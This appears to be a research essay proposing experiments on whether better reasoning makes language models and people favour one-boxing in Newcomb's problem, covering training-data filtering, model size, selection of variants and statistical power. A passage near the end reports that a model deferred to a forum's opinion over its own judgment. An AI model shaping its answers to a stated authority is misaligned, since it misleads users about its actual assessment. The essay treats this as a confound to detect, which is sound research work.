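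Language models might now predict someone's choice more easily by reading what that person has written. One blogger who could not recall ever writing about Newcomb's problem asked three chatbots to guess what the blogger would choose. All three correctly guessed one box. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability at 80%, mainly because the blogger was involved in communities where one-boxing is popular. Gemini cited a post the blogger had never written. The correct guesses are weak evidence of skill, since guessing one box for any LessWrong member would usually be right. A better trial would include many one-boxers and two-boxers from the same community.

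A predictor for Newcomb's problem should probably see a person's past decisions as well as their essays. Shapira, Madmon and Reichart found that in repeated interactions, the history of the interaction was important for predicting people's decisions, and the sentiment of the language was not enough by itself. A model may also predict people's choices without being able to tell people apart. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, but the model was choosing for itself, so this shows only that it shares common preferences.

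What the predictor uses also affects which theories the test can distinguish:

| Basis of the prediction | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, age and similar categories | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| A model of how the participant reasons | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| A simulation of the participant's thoughts | Possibly one box | One box | One box |

The second kind is best for testing the hypothesis, because both theories that usually favour one-boxing then recommend it, while CDT doesn't. The easiest way to predict a language model's choice is to run a copy of the model on the same question first, with settings that make the output repeatable. But this would be a simulation, so even a follower of CDT might take one box. A separate program trained on the model's answers to other questions would avoid this problem. To give the model a stake in its choice, the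 boxes could contain extra computing time for its assigned task.

### Changing ability and little else

The most informative experiment would be to train models of several sizes on the same texts, after removing everything about Newcomb-like problems. Larger models generally reason better, and none of these models could have learned to favour one-boxing from essays that argue for it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried similar filtering for medicine. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in the related subjects. For Newcomb's problem, the related subjects to keep would be logic, probability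 and causal inference.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. So a model that has never read about Newcomb's problem could probably learn the rules from a neutral description just before the test.

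However, a convincing experiment would probably need larger and much more expensive models than Rathi and Radford's. Their smaller models were too weak for exam questions to show whether filtering had worked, and even a model with 6.9 billion parameters may struggle to follow an argument about predictors. All the models in the experiment should receive the same further training, without any games against copies.

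Researchers could test the copying hypothesis directly by training one set of filtered models on essays for two-boxing and another on essays for one-boxing. If larger models lean more toward whichever side they read, they are probably copying. If they lean more toward one-boxing in both sets, better reasoning becomes a more plausible explanation.

The second way to change ability is to give the same model more or less time to reason. Anthropic has already tried this, but its models may have used the extra time to reproduce arguments from their training data. Filtered models' training data would contain no such arguments. The experimenters would first need to check that more reasoning improves the ability score, since otherwise they would not have changed ability.

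The third way is to teach people to reason better. The experimenters would randomly assign half the participants to a course in checking arguments and solving unfamiliar problems, and the other half to an equally long course in a subject such as art history. Both groups would answer attitude questions before and after. The reasoning course must be neutral about decision theory, which is difficult. For example, a statistics teacher who keeps repeating that correlation isn't causation might push students toward two-boxing without making them better reasoners.

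A teaching experiment would also need many participants. If each standard deviation of ability (a measure of how much people typically differ) raises endorsement by 0.3 standard deviations, and the course raises ability by half a standard deviation, endorsement should rise by 0.15 standard deviations. The experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this from the final answers alone. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that number.

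### Selecting three populations

The first link in the hypothesis, from competition to ability, needs a separate experiment. Suppose that researchers make 400 variants of one language model that differ somewhat in both reasoning ability and attitude to Newcomb's problem. They score the variants, keep the best quarter, make four new variants of each survivor and repeat. They do this with three populations, which differ in how the variants earn their scores:

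- Solitary tasks: each variant works alone on problems such as proving theorems or repairing software, and never meets a predictor or a copy of itself.
- Readable rules: each variant plays Newcomb's problem against predictors that can read its decision rule. They must read the rule itself, because two-boxers could otherwise carry the same marker as one-boxers and earn more.
- Group-relative reward: each variant plays prisoner's dilemmas against others from the same batch, and selection depends on how far its score is above the batch average, as in the training of Kimi K2.6.

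Only the first population isolates the hypothesis. The tasks there never reward one-boxing, so if it becomes more common, the cause must be something else they reward. In the second population, one-boxing could spread among variants that are no better at reasoning. In the third, defection could spread even if better reasoning favours one-boxing.

The three populations differ in what variants gain from other variants or predictors, not just in whether the researchers compare scores. Subtracting the average from everyone's score on a mathematics test would not change who did best. In the prisoner's dilemma, comparing scores matters because defectors gain at the expense of the cooperators they meet.

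The best quarter of a normally distributed population is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If ability correlates with one-boxing at 0.3 across the variants, selecting the best quarter by ability should raise one-boxing by 0.3 × 1.27 = 0.38 standard deviations. This assumes that new variants fully inherit both traits. If they inherit only half of the survivors' advantage in one-boxing, the next generation's increase is 0.19 standard deviations.

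Researchers should measure ability on subjects that the selection tasks don't cover. If variants selected for repairing software get better only at repairing software, competition has produced a narrow skill and the first link has failed. Researchers would also need a comparison population whose survivors they choose at random, because the share of one-boxers can drift by chance.

### What each hypothesis predicts

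The table shows how endorsement of one-boxing should change if each hypothesis were the whole explanation. In the first five rows, ability is assumed to rise. A dash means the hypothesis makes no prediction.

| Experiment | Chain | Direct selection | Independence | Copying | Drift toward two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, relevant texts removed | Up | No change | No change | No change | Down |
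| Larger models, only essays for two-boxing added | Up | No change | No change | Down | Down |
| Longer reasoning, relevant texts removed | Up | No change | No change | No change | Down |
| People taught to reason | Up | No change | No change | No change | Down |
| Selection on solitary tasks | Up | No change | No change | No change | Down |
| Selection with readable rules | Up if ability rises | Up | – | – | – |
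| Selection by group-relative reward | Up if ability rises | Down | – | – | – |

Direct selection and independence make the same predictions in the first five rows, and both could be true. Reasoning ability might have no effect on one-boxing even though competition often rewards one-boxing directly.

The second link fails if larger models, longer reasoning and teaching all improve ability without making subjects noticeably more likely to endorse one-boxing. If the effect appears in one kind of subject but not the other, the general claim is false, but a narrower one, for instance about language models only, could still be true. The whole chain fails if selection on solitary tasks produces better reasoners who are no more inclined to one-box. If those reasoners endorsed one-boxing more often but still took both boxes when something was at stake, the result wouldn't be enough to support the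 hypothesis.

Researchers need to define "noticeably" with a number before the test begins, or supporters could say that the effect was too small to detect. They might agree that a correlation below 0.1 is too weak to matter. If the true correlation is zero, they would need about 617 independent subjects for an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of 0.1 or more at the usual 5% error rate. A small study that finds no significant correlation wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

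### Release dates and related models

Until someone runs such experiments, researchers will mostly have to compare existing models, which become both more capable and more recent. Suppose that ability correlates with one-boxing at 0.8, and that each correlates with release date at 0.9. These figures are invented, but similar to those for Anthropic's models. The partial correlation is the correlation between ability and one-boxing that remains after adjusting for the release date:

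(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05.

Controlling for release date reduces the correlation between ability and one-boxing from 0.8 to −0.05. If release date affected one-boxing only through ability, the correlation between date and one-boxing would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the partial correlation would be about 0.50. But a partial correlation of −0.05 doesn't prove that ability is irrelevant. If the original correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.21. When ability and date are so closely linked, small measurement errors can change the result considerably, so it is better to vary ability experimentally.

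The number of subjects also limits what researchers can learn from existing models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% significance level, they need approximately:

| True correlation | Independent subjects needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

Finding 85 people is easy, but a study that records a single choice between one box and two needs more, because that choice is a cruder measure than a graded score. If people's underlying inclination to one-box correlates with ability at 0.3 and half of them take one box, the choice itself correlates with ability at only about 0.24, and the study needs about 135 people.

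Finding 85 independent language models is much harder, because so many come from the same few developers. Suppose a study has 90 models, ten from each of nine developers, and any two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 in both ability and attitude. A standard correction divides the number of models by 1 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 5.41, so the 90 models provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 falls from just over 80% to about 20%.

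Researchers can use the models' answers to check how similar the models are. Kundu and colleagues measured the similarity of two models partly by how often they gave the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would match about 34% of the time. The attitude questions are best for this, because two good models will agree on the capability questions by getting them right.

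### Signs of a failed test

The most common problem is probably that participants misread the scenario. Someone may think that their choice can still change what is in the box. A weak model may guess, which can create a false trend, as in the earlier example of a fixed bias. Experimenters can check for guessing by swapping the order of the answers, since guessers will often change their choice. Excluding everyone who fails a comprehension test removes mostly weaker reasoners and leaves an unusual group of them, so the results should also include an analysis of all participants.

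The experimenters can catch recited answers by changing the problem so that one-boxing is wrong under EDT, CDT and FDT. All three recommend taking both boxes if the transparent box holds $1,000,000 and the opaque one holds at most $1,000. A model that still takes one box is probably repeating what it has read about the usual version. Recitation is also a likely cause if one-boxing is common when the problem mentions boxes and predictors but not when it concerns job offers.

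When a measure is saturated, subjects cluster at the top or bottom of the scale. If the best five models all score about 98% on an ability test, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and ability will seem unrelated to one-boxing among them even if it isn't. Harder questions help with this. The same problem arises when every model gives the same answer to an attitude question, and there it helps to measure the point at which each model switches answers.

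Deference is harder to remove because a model may associate even a neutral question with somebody's opinion. After training, for example, Kimi K2.6 usually called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes in 20 attempts. Its written reasoning suggests that it reasoned its way to agreeing with the forum. To test for deference, experimenters can ask the same question in three versions, one that cites nobody, one that says philosophers favour one box and one that says they favour two. If stronger models change their answers more in response to the stated opinion, a trend towards one-boxing may reflect deference rather than a better understanding of the arguments.

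Filtering Newcomb's problem out of a model's training data may leave too much behind. Radford and colleagues trained an earlier model, GPT-2, on English documents that contained only occasional French phrases, yet it picked up some basic French. A few sentences about Newcomb's problem in essays on other subjects might be enough to teach a large model the usual answer. To check for this, researchers could describe half of the problem and see whether the filtered model supplies the rest.

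Filtering may also remove text that teaches reasoning, and the effect could depend on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a small model did better when low-quality text was removed, but larger models trained for long enough did better with all the data. Removing a subject may work differently, but if it doesn't, the largest models in the experiment would lose the most ability, and a real effect of ability on one-boxing might look weaker than it is. A sign of this would be a gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the general ability test that widens with model size. It would also help to train another set of models after removing the same amount of text on an unrelated philosophical subject. If those models lose just as much ability, the cause is the loss of philosophical text in general rather than anything specific to Newcomb's problem.
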